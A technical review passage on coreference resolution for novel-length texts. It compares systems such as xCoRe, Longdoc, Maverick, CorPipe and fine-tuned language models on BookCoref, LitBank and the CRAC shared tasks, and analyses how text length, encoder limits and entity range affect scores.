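In tests by Gupta and colleagues, cutting LitBank into eight parts lowered their hierarchical system's score from 78.45 to 75.13, a loss of 3.3 points. xCoRe also lost 3.3 points, yet the two systems are 20 points apart on BookCoref. Some of that gap comes from differences in testing, because Gupta and colleagues left singletons out of their LitBank test and the xCoRe paper used another group's implementation of their system. Even so, the split LitBank test does not capture whatever separates the two systems on novels.

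xCoRe also loses more when the pieces don't form a continuous text. On ECB+, a collection of news articles grouped by topic, it scored 58.9 on single articles and 40.3 when it had to link entities across all the articles on a topic.

### Spreading name matches through the book

Names are the most reliable evidence for a link between distant chapters, and several systems treat them separately. BookNLP's developers used hand-made sets of aliases. *GraphLit* leaves out coreference and links names by rules that take likely gender into account. The program infers gender first from a title such as "Mrs", then from a list of about 8,000 first names, then from pronouns within three words of the name.

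Bourgois and Poibeau use the coreference model to determine which names match. Their pipeline scores pairs of mentions and, for names and noun phrases, looks back at most 300 mentions. That limit would prevent it from linking Ruth back to chapter 2. But two of a character's names may occur near each other in many places in the novel. If the model links "Sir Ralph Brown" and "Raphael" wherever it can compare them, the pipeline links every pair of those names in the book, however far apart they are.

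The pipeline also uses the model's confident rejections of links. In "Ralph and Mr. Delmare", the "and" makes it almost certain that these are two men, so the pipeline blocks any later merge of their chains. It processes the most confident decisions first, so the blocks are in place before it reaches the doubtful ones. xCoRe has no such safeguard.

They tested the two changes together on their 31 French texts, supplying the correct mentions:

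| Method | MUC | B³ | CEAF-φ4 | CoNLL F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 94.61 | 62.95 | 60.36 | 72.64 |
| With name matches and blocks | 94.45 | 67.32 | 61.18 | 74.32 |

The gain of 1.68 points is an average over texts of very different lengths. The method makes almost no difference on texts under 2,000 tokens, but it raises B³ by 5 to 10 points on texts over 20,000 tokens. MUC falls slightly, as expected from a method that adds only a few long links. The method needs no extra training, and other systems that score pairs of mentions could presumably adopt it.

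The pipeline still scored only 65.15 on the three complete novels, even with the correct mentions supplied. The method helps only when two names for a character appear in the same stretch of text, or when the same name recurs. If Ruth returns as Mrs Voss and nobody calls her Ruth for several chapters, the model has no local decision to spread. The method also can't help with characters who have no name, such as "the captain". And if the crew call both Ruth and her sister "Miss Calder", it spreads a wrong local decision through the whole book as easily as a right one.

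### Starting from a list of characters

The pipeline that Martinelli and colleagues built to label BookCoref's training novels goes further and starts from the names. They compiled a list of characters for each book from Wikidata and online study guides, with 27 names on average. The pipeline then works in four steps:

1. A program trained to link names to entries in a database links each name or noun phrase in the novel to a character on the list. It ignores pronouns.
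2. A language model, Qwen2 7B, checks each link. It gets about 400 words of surrounding text and answers yes or no to whether the phrase refers to that character. The pipeline drops the links it rejects.
3. Maverick takes each window of 1,500 words and adds the remaining mentions, mostly pronouns, to the chains that the names have started. Because each chain carries a name from the list, the pipeline joins the windows by putting together all the chains with the same name.
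4. Maverick-xl repeats the expansion on groups of ten windows, to catch characters whom a single window mentions but never names.

The table gives the results on the three hand-annotated novels. Precision and recall measure how well the pipeline assigns mentions to the right character.

| Stage | Precision | Recall | CoNLL F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matches with the listed names only | 95.6 | 18.9 | 17.9 |
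| Step 1, linking names and noun phrases | 88.6 | 30.9 | 34.2 |
| Step 2, checking with a language model | 93.8 | 29.8 | 33.9 |
| Step 3, expanding inside windows | 90.3 | 80.4 | 77.7 |
| Step 4, expanding in groups of ten | 83.2 | 89.8 | 80.5 |

The language model's check lowers the score at that step from 34.2 to 33.9, but it raises the final score from 74.7 to 80.5, because a wrong link in step 1 can cause pronouns to be linked to the same wrong character in step 3. In one sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, Miss Bingley sees that "her brother" is in love. Step 1 linked the phrase to Mr Darcy. Without the check, Maverick then linked the "him" that follows to Darcy as well. With the check, the wrong label was removed, and Maverick correctly linked both to Charles Bingley.

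The list clearly accounts for much of the 80.5, but matching names alone is not enough. Exact matches with the list score only 17.9, and Maverick finds most of the mentions within individual windows. The list links chains across windows. The pipeline never has to determine whether the Ruth of chapter 30 is the Ruth of chapter 2, because both chains carry the same label.

The best evidence for this is a comparison with xCoRe, which scored 78.4 on the same novels with perfect chains inside every window. The pipeline scored 80.5 despite making local mistakes, so information about the cast helped at least as much as perfect chains within windows. The comparison is loose because the window sizes differ and Qwen2 may have memorized parts of these famous novels.

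The list also raises the score by excluding invented characters, as well as the houses and ships that systems trained on LitBank mark. The annotators worked from the same lists, so the pipeline started with the exact set of people in the reference, which none of the systems it outscored had. Maverick-xl as released scored 41.2 on the same books, and the 39-point difference reflects all of these advantages together.

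A list can also be incomplete. The one for *The Brothers Karamazov* has 12 names, and the one for *War and Peace* has 32, though that novel has hundreds of characters. The annotators used the same lists, so scoring the pipeline against their work can't reveal the omissions. Most novels have no study guide, so a program would have to compile the list itself and work out that Ruth Calder and Mrs Voss are the same person. If it listed her twice, the pipeline would treat her as two characters throughout the book. Martinelli and colleagues did not test the pipeline with an automatically compiled list, which would give a fairer score to compare with Longdoc's 67.0.

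## What happens when models trained on short texts are given longer ones

The systems in the BookCoref test learned coreference from texts of at most a few thousand tokens, and their scores dropped when they processed full books. The short training texts may explain part of that drop, but long texts also differ from short ones in other ways, and most experiments change several of these at once.

### How the score falls as texts get longer

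In *BERT for Coreference Resolution* (2019), Joshi, Levy and colleagues grouped OntoNotes documents by length and found that scores were generally lower for longer documents. The long and short documents were different texts, though, so the long ones may have been harder for reasons other than length.

Bourgois and Poibeau reduced this problem by cutting the same texts to different lengths. For each sample length L, they split every document in their French corpus longer than L tokens into consecutive samples of L tokens and ran their pipeline on each sample as if it were a complete document. They averaged the scores over each document's samples and then over the documents, so every document counted equally regardless of how many samples it yielded.

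The score fell as L grew, and much of the fall came at the short end. Spreading name matches through the text raised the curve by about 3 points on samples longer than 2,000 tokens, but it did not flatten it. The paper gives exact scores at four lengths, with the pipeline finding the mentions itself:

| Tokens per text | MUC | B³ | CEAF-φ4 | CoNLL F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,105 | 84.6 | 74.8 | 63.3 | 73.2 |
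| 3,578 | 88.3 | 68.8 | 47.2 | 68.1 |
| 37,000 | 92.8 | 52.4 | 32.9 | 59.3 |
| 76,000 | 95.0 | 47.5 | 37.5 | 60.0 |

The three scores in the top row average 74.2, so that row probably contains a misprint. Adding about four printed pages to a 2,105-token text lowers the score by 5 or 6 points. Making the resulting text ten times longer lowers it by another 9 points, and doubling the length after that doesn't lower it further.

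The last step is the least reliable, because the set of documents shrinks as L grows. The longest of the 28 older excerpts in the corpus has 30,987 tokens, so beyond that length only the three novels remain. One of them, *Manon Lescaut*, has 71,219 tokens, which is too few for the bottom row. If that row follows the same procedure as the others, it uses only one sample from each of the other two novels. The slight recovery could mean that the missing novel is harder.

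With the correct mentions supplied, the pipeline scored 79.56 on test excerpts of 2,000 tokens and 65.15 on the three complete novels, which the paper lists here at 93,019 tokens on average. MUC rose from 92.4 on the excerpts to 96.6 on the novels, while B³ fell from 70.7 to 52.4 and CEAF-φ4 from 75.6 to 46.5. The two test sets contain different texts, so differences other than length may also have affected the 14-point gap.

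### Four effects of length

Longer texts can lower a system's score in at least four ways. A system trained on short examples may not have learned to handle a character who disappears for ten chapters. Its encoder may be unable to read the whole text at once. A longer text also has more entities to which the system could wrongly link a new mention. And the score can fall even if the system makes mistakes at a constant rate, as with the program that loses track of Ruth Calder once every ten windows.

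The French experiment keeps two of these constant. Bourgois and Poibeau trained each model on all the other texts in the corpus, including whole novels, whatever the length of the test samples. Their encoder always reads overlapping segments of the same length.

The number of candidates also stops growing early. The corpus has one mention about every eight tokens, so the pipeline's limit of 300 mentions for names and noun phrases covers roughly 2,400 tokens, and its limit for pronouns is much shorter. Beyond that length, longer samples give a mention no more candidates, yet the score keeps falling. This further fall probably comes from links longer than the limit allows and from ordinary mistakes that add up over a longer text. MUC, which mostly reflects local links, rises at every step, so there is no sign that the pipeline gets worse at linking a mention to its neighbours.

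### Whether the scores alone cause the fall

Poot and van Cranenburgh (2020), in *A Benchmark of Rule-Based and Neural Coreference Resolution*, tested whether coreference scores fall on longer texts because of how the scores are calculated. They ran two systems on Dutch novels, cut off the output at different points, and scored only the part before the cut. As that part got longer, the scores of e2e-Dutch, a neural system, fell, but those of dutchcoref, a rule-based system, did not. They concluded that the scoring method does not inherently produce lower scores for longer texts.

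That conclusion is fair, since one system with a flat curve is enough to show that length does not force scores down. But the metrics may still have contributed to the fall in e2e-Dutch's scores, because the effect of length depends on the kind of mistake a system makes. Suppose a program merges two captains on page 1, and both appear equally often from then on. Its B³ and CEAF-φ4 are low and stay the same at any length, so its curve is flat even though its output is bad throughout. A program that splits characters every few chapters has a falling curve, even if it does better than the first program on a short text. The test does not show which kind of mistake dutchcoref makes.

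Cutting the output also lets the number of candidates vary. These systems link each mention to earlier ones, so a mention on page 15 has more candidates to be confused with than a mention on page 1, and a longer scored part contains more of these later mentions. The corpus averages only 5,102 tokens per novel, so the curves stop well short of book length.

### More candidates

Shridhar and colleagues varied the number of candidate antecedents that one system keeps for each mention. Raising it from 10 to 50 improved the score from 73.4 to 74.0 on all of LongtoNotes, and from 70.4 to 71.6 on the long documents that the annotators had rejoined. These gains measure the benefit of keeping more candidates, but not how much the score falls when a text mentions more people.

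Three systems trained on OntoNotes scored 4 to 5 points lower on documents with more than 40 chains than on documents with fewer. But documents with more chains also tend to be longer, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the number of entities from the other effects of length.

The best evidence so far comes from reading a whole book at once, which lowered the score by 8.8 points for fine-tuned Maverick-xl and by 0.9 for Longdoc. Both had trained on the same windows, so the difference suggests that the number of candidates matters a good deal for systems like Maverick-xl, which compare individual mentions.

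### The encoder's input limit

Several experiments vary how much text the encoder reads. *ÚFAL CorPipe at CRAC 2023* (Straka, 2023) describes CorPipe, an encoder-based system that won the multilingual shared task that year and again in 2026. Straka trained it on inputs of 512 tokens and then ran it on shorter and longer ones without retraining. This was possible because its encoder, mT5, represents the distance between tokens instead of numbering each position, so it has no fixed maximum length. The scores are averages over development texts from 17 corpora in 12 languages.

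| Input length at test (tokens) | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 | 2,560 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL F1 | 66.9 | 71.2 | 72.8 | 74.0 | 74.4 | 74.8 | 74.5 |

A model trained on 512-token inputs therefore worked better with five times as much text, which is evidence against the idea that systems fail as soon as the input exceeds their training length. The small dip at 4,096 tokens comes almost entirely from the Turkish corpus, where the gain shrank from 8.6 points at 2,560 tokens to 3.1 at 4,096. No other corpus changed by more than 0.3 points between those two lengths.

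The average probably understates the benefit for long texts, because many of the documents are short. On one German corpus, the score did not change between 512 and 4,096 tokens. Its documents average about 190 words, so the longer inputs contained nothing new. *CorPipe at CRAC 2025* (2025) reports the same levelling off with newer data, where the score rose by more than 2 points from 512 to 1,024 tokens and by less than 0.5 from 1,024 to 2,560.

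Input length also distorts comparisons between encoders. At 512 tokens, XLM-R-large scored 1.1 points higher than mT5-large, but it splits text into fewer, longer tokens, so its input contained more words. When Straka gave it only as much text as mT5 could fit in 512 tokens, it scored 0.1 points lower than mT5-large.

In CorPipe the input length limits both how much text the encoder processes and how far back a mention can link, so these results combine both effects. Shridhar and colleagues came closer to testing the encoder alone by reducing the test-time input of a Longformer-based system from 4,096 tokens to 384. The score dropped clearly on LongtoNotes but stayed about the same on OntoNotes. The drop was large for magazine articles, which are six times longer in LongtoNotes than in OntoNotes, and negligible for Bible texts, which are only 1.4 times longer.

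*Aggregating Crowdsourced and Automatic Judgments to Scale Up a Corpus* (2022) compares Longformer with RoBERTa, a similar encoder that takes shorter inputs. Longformer scored 0.9 points higher on documents under 2,000 tokens and 2 points higher on longer ones. Joshi and colleagues had found that BERT, an earlier encoder, did not benefit from longer inputs. It did worst on OntoNotes at its longest setting, 512 tokens.

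In a text as long as a novel, a longer input only raises the limit on how far apart linked mentions can be. *CorPipe at CRAC 2026* (2026) reports that its system cannot link mentions more than 2,560 tokens apart, and that attempts to link mentions across segments with the existing models failed. The paper suggests including such links in training. The failed attempts are one of the few direct signs that a linking component must be trained on long links before it can make them, although the paper gives no numbers for them.

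The shared task's scores barely reflect this limit. CorPipe had the highest score, 82.5, on the French literary texts, which average about 9,600 words. But Novák and colleagues found that the entities in its output spanned much shorter distances than those in the reference. CorPipe can link a character's frequent mentions in short steps, so the limit affects only characters who go unmentioned for longer than a segment.

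### Training on longer texts

Toshniwal and colleagues trained Longdoc on one corpus and tested it on others. When trained on OntoNotes, it scored 79.0 there and 54.8 on LitBank, where the documents are more than four times as long. The longer documents may not explain the drop, because Longdoc did about as badly when trained on LitBank and tested on the much shorter OntoNotes documents, scoring 77.2 on LitBank and 56.6 on OntoNotes. The version trained on OntoNotes also scored only 44.3 on PreCo, a corpus of reading-exam texts with 337 words each.

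Differences in annotation explain much of this. OntoNotes leaves out singletons, while LitBank includes them. Toshniwal and colleagues added 60,000 automatically detected singletons to the OntoNotes training data without making any document longer. When they also supplied the correct mentions at test time, the score on LitBank rose from 61.7 to 81.5. When the system found its own mentions, the gain was only 2 points, probably because the two corpora also differ in which phrases count as mentions.

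LongtoNotes allows a much cleaner comparison because it has the same text as OntoNotes. Shridhar and colleagues trained three systems on the short version and again on the long version, then tested each on both. The table gives the CoNLL F1 on the original short parts and on the rejoined documents, which average 2,615 tokens.

| System | Short test, short training | Short test, long training | Long test, short training | Long test, long training |
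|---|---|---|---|---|
| Span-based (SpanBERT) | 77.4 | 76.8 | 70.8 | 71.5 |
| Token-level (Longformer) | 80.4 | 79.1 | 79.8 | 80.3 |
| Entity memory (an early Longdoc) | 76.4 | 76.6 | 68.2 | 70.2 |

Training on the long version helped all three systems on long documents, but only by 0.5 to 2.0 points. Repeated runs differed by about 0.1, so the gains are probably real. The entity-memory system gained the most, which makes sense because it has to learn which entities to keep in memory and can only learn this from texts where some of them go unmentioned for a while.

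The gains are small compared with the 6.6 and 8.2 points that the systems with short encoder inputs lost between the short and long tests. The Longformer system, which takes longer inputs, lost only 0.6 points. Some of these differences come from genre, because the rejoined documents include no newswire. Still, for texts of a few thousand tokens, the encoder's input limit seems to matter more than the length of the training texts.

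Training code also usually caps how much of a document goes into each example, so long training documents can still produce short examples. The span-based system's cap was what the paper calls three sentences. Raising it to 20 had little effect, which again suggests that training length matters little at this scale. But the rejoined documents are about a thirtieth of the length of a BookCoref test novel, so the result may not hold for books.

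### What training on novels changed

Training on the automatically labelled BookCoref novels raised Longdoc's full-book score from 46.6 to 67.0, but this result doesn't show what training on whole books would do. Martinelli and colleagues cut all 50 novels into windows of 1,500 tokens before training, because the encoders' input limits and the memory needed ruled out using whole books. The systems were therefore trained on about 7,200 short documents, which included no links between windows.

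These windows were even shorter than the LitBank excerpts that Dual cache and Maverick-xl were previously trained on, so longer training texts cannot explain why the two systems improved. The amount of text is a better explanation, because the novels contain 10.8 million tokens, about 50 times as many as all of LitBank. The novels' labels also mark only characters, as the test's labels do.

The systems also improved on isolated windows, as we would expect if they had mainly learned the task better. The table shows how many points each system gained from training on the novels.

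| System | CoNLL F1, full-book | CoNLL F1, split-input | B³, full-book | B³, split-input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longdoc | 20.4 | 15.9 | 10.3 | 11.1 |
| Dual cache | 10.0 | 12.5 | 7.0 | 6.7 |
| Maverick-xl | 19.8 | 15.7 | 19.7 | 12.7 |

Longdoc's B³ gain was no larger on whole books than on windows. Its extra gain in CoNLL F1 on whole books came mostly from CEAF-φ4, which penalises every chain that doesn't refer to a character. Maverick-xl is the exception, with a B³ gain 7 points larger on whole books. Proposing fewer irrelevant mentions may have helped it, since each one could be linked wrongly.

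Because the systems do so much better on windows, Martinelli and colleagues conclude that a lack of manually annotated training texts does not fully explain the lower scores on whole books. They may be right, but the result does not show how training length affects scores, because no system was trained on anything longer than a window.

The difference in length probably matters, because Longdoc's matching decisions depend partly on how many mentions an entity has and how far back the last one was. A training window has about 135 character mentions in total, while the average character in the test novels has 359. The distance since the last mention can't exceed 1,500 tokens in training, but it can be ten times that in a novel. The network therefore has to handle cases unlike any it was trained on.

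Longdoc also builds its entities from the correct answers during training. In use, it builds them from its own earlier decisions, and in a novel a wrong decision can affect thousands of later ones. Longer training texts would not fix this unless the training also included the system's own mistakes. One system in the 2026 competition, DAggerCoref, trained its linking step partly on mentions it had predicted. It still lost accuracy on documents with long entity ranges, though its training included errors only in the mentions, not in the chains.

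### Language models fine-tuned on short passages

The same competition allows an indirect comparison for large language models. Two teams fine-tuned the same model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, and finished half a point apart overall. When Novák and colleagues sorted the test documents by entity range, one system kept its accuracy on documents with the longest ranges, while the other lost roughly 15 points.

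The system that still did well on long texts worked through them six sentences at a time and took in at most 3,072 tokens. The other could take in 55,000 tokens, but it also used a moving window on most of the long literary texts. So a model working in small steps can do well on long texts if it gets its earlier output as context. But the systems also differed in their tags and training schedules, and neither was trained at two lengths, so the comparison can't show how much training length contributed.

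### An experiment that would separate the causes

A direct test would pair each of several training lengths with each of several test lengths. The BookCoref training novels could be cut into windows of 1,500, 6,000 and 24,000 tokens and also left whole. One copy of a system would train on each version, and every copy would then process the same test novels at all four lengths, giving sixteen combinations.

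Copies tested at the same length get the same text, candidates and scoring, so any difference between their scores comes from training length. If, on full novels, the copy trained on whole books scores 10 points higher than the one trained on 1,500-token windows, but the two score the same on short windows, the short training texts caused the gap. If all four copies lose the same amount as the test texts get longer, something else is causing the loss, and longer training texts will not help.

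Scoring each output both as a whole and inside 1,500-token windows would show how much of the remaining loss comes from links between windows. Every copy should encode the text in segments of the same size, so that the encoder's limit doesn't affect the comparison. A second round could then vary only the segment size.

Memory is the main obstacle, mostly because current systems adjust the encoder during training. Bourgois and Poibeau kept their encoder fixed and trained only the smaller networks, on a card with 6 gigabytes of memory. The same approach might work for Longdoc's linking step. An encoder already fine-tuned on windows could process each novel once, and the linking step could then train on the stored results for the whole book. The encoder could not adapt to long texts, so the test would cover only the linking step.

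The copies would also need the same number of training updates. Fifty novels provide 7,200 windows but only 50 whole books, so with the same number of passes through the data, the copy trained on windows would be updated far more often. Shridhar and colleagues had to train on LongtoNotes for the same number of steps as on OntoNotes to maintain accuracy.

Each combination would need several runs, since Straka's results varied enough between runs that Straka trained every configuration seven times and kept the best five. The test would also need more than three novels. At the rate that Bourgois and Poibeau report, annotating ten more novels of 100,000 tokens each would take about 400 hours, as long as it took to annotate all of LongtoNotes.

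## Large language models that mark up coreference in long texts

Some language models accept inputs longer than a novel, but to mark up coreference they also have to write the text out again. Three of the four language-model systems in the 2026 competition therefore processed their longest texts in pieces.

### Copying the text with numbers

A model that copies the opening of the sea novel and adds a numbered tag to each mention might write, "Ruth Calder (1) came aboard with her (1) brother (2). The captain (3) greeted the new surgeon (1) and showed her (1) to a cabin." A program then collects all the mentions numbered 1 into one chain.

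How much the tags lengthen the text depends on their format. Bourgois, Seminck and Poibeau (2026), in *Closing the Gap at CRAC 2026*, give a short example sentence with four mentions. It has 10 tokens without tags, 29 with the tags that the competition's organisers supplied, and 56 with fully spelled-out tags.

Models also make copying mistakes. In the 2025 competition, some got stuck in loops or broke the tag format. A program therefore has to align the output with the original before scoring. The program by Bourgois and colleagues first finds words that occur exactly once in each text and uses them as fixed points. It repeats the search between those points, matches the remaining words approximately, and moves each tag to the corresponding word of the original.

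Wrong entity numbers are harder to repair. Suppose a model tags a novel a few sentences at a time, with the last few pages of its own tagged output as context. In chapter 2, it tags Ruth as entity 2. By chapter 30, those pages no longer contain a 2, so when a harbour master appears, the model may give him that number. Ruth and the harbour master are then in one chain, although every link within chapter 30 is correct.

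Earlier teams had proposed three remedies: supplying the whole tagged document at every step, listing the unused numbers, and keeping a separate record of the coreference chains.

### The best language-model system of 2026

Bourgois and colleagues use a fourth remedy, in which a program renumbers the entities before each step. Their fine-tuned version of Gemma 3 27B tags six sentences at a time and sees up to 3,072 tokens of the preceding text, including the tags it has already written. The program numbers the entities in that preceding text from 0 in order of appearance. If there are seven, they become 0 to 6, and any new ones get 7, 8 and so on. Afterwards the program converts these numbers into ones that are unique across the document, so a new entity can't receive a number that already belongs to an earlier one.

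The renumbering prevents one kind of merge, but it guarantees a split when someone returns after a long absence. If Ruth's earlier mentions are no longer in view, the system has no number for her and must treat her as new. The training data follow the same rule, so the model is never trained to link a mention to someone outside its view.

They tested each design choice on a 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, assuming that the improvements would carry over to the larger model. The scores are averages over the 27 development sets. From the short-tags row onwards, each row adds one change to the row above.

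| Version | CoNLL F1 |
|---|---|
| The organisers' tags | 48.22 |
| Fully spelled-out tags | 45.33 |
| Short tags that open and close each mention | 51.03 |
| Cleaning the output after every step | 51.04 |
| Renumbering the entities in view | 51.44 |
| One tag after each mention's headword | 54.40 |
| Further training on each dataset separately | 61.37 |

With renumbering, the score rose on 17 datasets and fell on 10, so the gain is less stable than Bourgois and colleagues suggest when they call it moderate but stable. On the two corpora with the longest texts, the score rose by 0.7 points in French and fell by 0.7 in Dutch. The small model was given only 250 words of earlier text, so renumbering may matter more or less in the final system, where they did not test it separately.

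Tagging only the headword ("captain" in "the captain") raised the score by 3 points, more than the other changes to the format. It shortens the output, and the model does not have to mark where each phrase begins and ends. It also suits the competition's main score, which matches mentions by their headwords alone. The final system's test score fell from 74.32 to 41.83 when the organisers required the exact phrase. Anyone who needs the full phrase would have to recover it with another program.

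The last step is further training on each corpus separately, to account for differences in annotation rules. Two of the French corpora contain similar literary texts, but one has 13.6 marked mentions per 100 tokens and the other has 27.9, because the first covers only certain types of entity. After training on all the corpora together, the small model marked 22.3 per 100 tokens in the first and 19.9 in the second, both close to the average of the two corpora's rates. The separate training raised the overall score by 7 points, but a comparable amount of further training on all the corpora together raised it by almost 6, so most of the gain came from the extra training rather than from specialisation.

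### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

*Findings of the Fourth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (Novák, Konopík and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best language model scored 62.96 in 2025, 12.9 points below the best encoder system's 75.84. In 2026 the gap was 2.8 points, with the language model of Bourgois and colleagues at 74.32 and Straka's (2026) encoder system, CorPipe, at 77.11. CorPipe reached that score by averaging the predictions of seven trained copies. A single copy, which Straka also entered, scored 76.18, less than 2 points above the language model.

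Part of the 2025 gap came from faulty implementation. Hejman, Pražák and Konopík (2025), in *Fine-Tuned Llama for Multilingual Text-to-Text Coreference Resolution*, describe a system that finished last among the four language models but scored highest of them on 10 of 22 datasets. It scored zero on Ancient Hebrew because very long sequences had disrupted its training. After the competition, they fixed the problems they had found, and the system beat every other language-model entry. *Generative Multilingual Coreference Resolution at CRAC 2026* (Hejman, Pražák and Konopík, 2026) describes their next system, which uses Gemma 3 27B with headword tags like the winner's and scored 73.83.

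Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only language model in the 2026 competition used without fine-tuning. It scored 46.19, about 8 points below the 54.54 of the organisers' baseline, a much older encoder design that they retrain every year. In *Landcore*, Pavelka (2026) gave the model detailed instructions for each language, written with help from another language model. Novák and colleagues add that the prompt usually contained three tagged examples of up to 500 words. They conclude that examples alone were not enough to pass the baseline, even with what they call a frontier-level model.

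That conclusion holds for this entry, which used a model from Anthropic's small, fast Haiku line, but it is little evidence about stronger models. In 2025, an entry that gave Gemini 2.5 Pro tagged examples, also without fine-tuning, scored 61.74 against a baseline of 56.01. It used up to 300,000 tokens of input, and its score rose with the number of examples. The two competitions used different sets of corpora, but the baseline's scores on the English corpus LitBank were almost the same in both years, at 66.0 and 66.2. On LitBank, Gemini scored 70.4 and Haiku 63.0.

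Most of Haiku's shortfall comes from omitted pronouns rather than from losing track of people. In 11 of the 27 datasets, the annotators marked pronouns that the writer left out, as in the Spanish "dice" ("he says" or "she says"). A system has to insert these pronouns before it can link them, and the baseline had a component trained to do this, which the language models were not allowed to use. On those 11 datasets, Haiku averaged 40.1 and the baseline 54.5. On the other 16, Haiku averaged 50.4 and the baseline 54.5.

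A prompted model must also infer from a few examples what each group of annotators counted as a mention. On the more densely annotated French corpus, Haiku scored only 20.7. A reader who understood the story perfectly but followed different annotation rules would lose points in the same way.

Novák and colleagues warned in 2025 against concluding that language models are unsuited to marking coreference. They noted that CorPipe had been adapted to this collection of corpora for years and the language models for a few months, and that chatbot users rarely see the models confuse who is who.

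A later test used a stronger model, but on short texts. *What's the Point?*, a June 2026 paper on sign language processing, measured how accurately language models linked entities in three documents from a British Sign Language corpus. Accuracy was 82% to 88% for ChatGPT 5.2 and 76% to 93% for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Most of the models in the paper's preliminary trials failed to produce stable or well-structured clusters. Accuracy isn't comparable with CoNLL F1, and a person needed only about five minutes to label each document, so the results don't show how well the models would link entities in a novel.

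### Ordering documents by entity range

An overall average mostly reflects short texts. To test how systems handle characters who recur over long distances, Novák and colleagues used entity range. They summarise each document or corpus by the 95th percentile of its entity ranges, excluding singletons.

Document length would be a poor substitute. The texts in the Ancient Greek corpus, whose annotators looked back only 13 sentences, average about 3,400 words but have a 95th percentile of 290. The LitBank excerpts are shorter but have a 95th percentile of 1,939.

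The analysis has three steps:

1. Novák and colleagues split the test sets into individual documents and calculated each system's CoNLL F1 on every one.
2. They put the documents in order of their 95th-percentile range.
3. They averaged the scores over a group of documents totalling 50,000 tokens and moved that group along the order. They fixed the number of tokens rather than documents because short-range documents contain few entities, which makes their scores erratic.

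CorPipe and Bourgois and colleagues' system kept their accuracy as the range grew, while the other systems got clearly worse. The two Gemma systems were about equal for ranges between 1,000 and 2,000 words, and Hejman and colleagues' system was slightly ahead on the documents just below that. Hejman and colleagues' system dropped 15 points only on the longest ranges, where Bourgois and colleagues' system scored highest.

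Novák and colleagues point out that genre, language and annotation rules also change along that order. Only six corpora have a 95th percentile above 1,500 words, and the longest ranges are concentrated in three of them. The table gives the test scores on all six.

| Corpus | 95th-percentile range (words) | Bourgois and colleagues | Hejman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| French LitBank | 11,583 | 80.2 | 60.5 |
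| Dutch OpenBoek | 8,708 | 77.4 | 66.1 |
| French Democrat | 7,440 | 74.5 | 66.7 |
| English FantasyCoref | 2,087 | 78.8 | 80.2 |
| French ANCOR | 2,073 | 77.3 | 77.5 |
| English LitBank | 1,939 | 85.4 | 84.6 |

Hejman and colleagues processed most datasets one whole document at a time. To reduce computation, they used an overlapping moving window on four of them, the first three in the table and a small Latin corpus. On the other 23 datasets they averaged 75.8, compared with 74.6 for Bourgois and colleagues, so their lower overall score comes entirely from the four windowed corpora. The 15-point drop could reflect a weakness in how their method passes entities from one window to the next, rather than a general difficulty with long ranges. A run on whole documents would settle the question, but they haven't published one.

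Novák and colleagues ordered whole documents because a score for long-range entities alone proved too harsh near the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1,500 words and Ruth's mentions span 1,550. If a system misses only the last mention, which comes 100 words after the one before, its chain spans 1,450 words. The score would leave that chain out and treat Ruth as completely missing. Applying the threshold only to the reference chains would solve this for recall, but precision would still need a rule for choosing which of the system's chains to check, and a rule based on range has the same problem.

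The documents were also ordered by the longest gap between two neighbouring mentions of any entity, which is closer to the point where a system with a limited view loses track of an entity. The graph looked much the same because each document's score was unchanged and the two orderings were similar.

### Why a short view was enough

Oddly, the best system on the longest ranges can't link a mention to anything outside its last 3,072 tokens. The appendices to the 2026 results help explain this by listing how far each system's chains extend on the French LitBank and Dutch OpenBoek test sets.

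In the table, "range" is the 95th percentile in words and "chains" includes singletons. PortNLP is a fine-tuned version of the language model Qwen-3-14B.

| System | French F1 | French range | French chains | Dutch F1 | Dutch range | Dutch chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | | 4,435 | 1,218 | | 4,183 | 1,611 |
| CorPipe (seven copies) | 82.5 | 1,474 | 1,382 | 74.7 | 451 | 2,115 |
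| Bourgois and colleagues | 80.2 | 2,246 | 1,201 | 77.4 | 502 | 1,909 |
| Hejman and colleagues | 60.5 | 9,370 | 886 | 66.1 | 476 | 2,069 |
| PortNLP | 54.9 | 6,729 | 5,556 | 72.9 | 99 | 1,992 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.7 | 3,575 | 1,205 | 39.3 | 5,798 | 433 |

The winning system's chains are too short. Its range is about half the reference figure in French and less than an eighth of it in Dutch, even though it scored highest in Dutch. It evidently loses track of entities that go unmentioned for a while, as its design implies.

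The system still keeps track of the main characters, though. The longest chain in the French reference has 934 mentions, and the system's longest has 974. In Dutch the figures are 479 and 502. Like CorPipe, the system can follow a protagonist from one mention to the next, because its context always includes an earlier mention with the right entity number. Bourgois and colleagues found that the nearest antecedent is within the previous 3,072 tokens for 99.84% of mentions in the training and development data.

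The remaining mentions barely affect the score. MUC and B³ depend mostly on the large chains, and splitting a minor character's mentions into two chains adds only one chain to the hundreds that CEAF-φ4 compares. So a document with a long entity range does not necessarily test whether a system can link distant mentions. A system can score well by linking each mention of the hero to a nearby one, even if it fails to connect the innkeeper's appearances at the beginning and the end.

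The French output of Hejman and colleagues has too few chains, and the chains extend too far. It has only 341 singletons, compared with 843 in the reference. Many people and places mentioned once must have ended up in another entity's chain. This would happen if the model reused chain numbers after its window had moved on, but the published counts can't confirm the cause. On the Dutch texts, the same method produced chains that were too short.

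PortNLP shows the two faults even more clearly. It works on pieces of 500 to 700 characters and keeps a list of up to 30 active entities, ranked by how often and how recently they appeared, much like the stores in Dual cache. In French it output about 280 chains with a range above 6,729 words, if the table's percentiles count singletons, as they appear to. The reference has about 60 chains with a range above 4,435 words. Most of PortNLP's long chains must therefore be false, so the entity list did not stop the model from attaching mentions to the wrong entities. In Dutch almost all its chains were very short.

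Claude Haiku's ranges are the closest to the reference in both languages, but its scores are the lowest in the table. It left out many mentions, putting only 1,500 into chains on the Dutch texts, where the reference has 3,632. A realistic range does not show whether the chains contain the right mentions.

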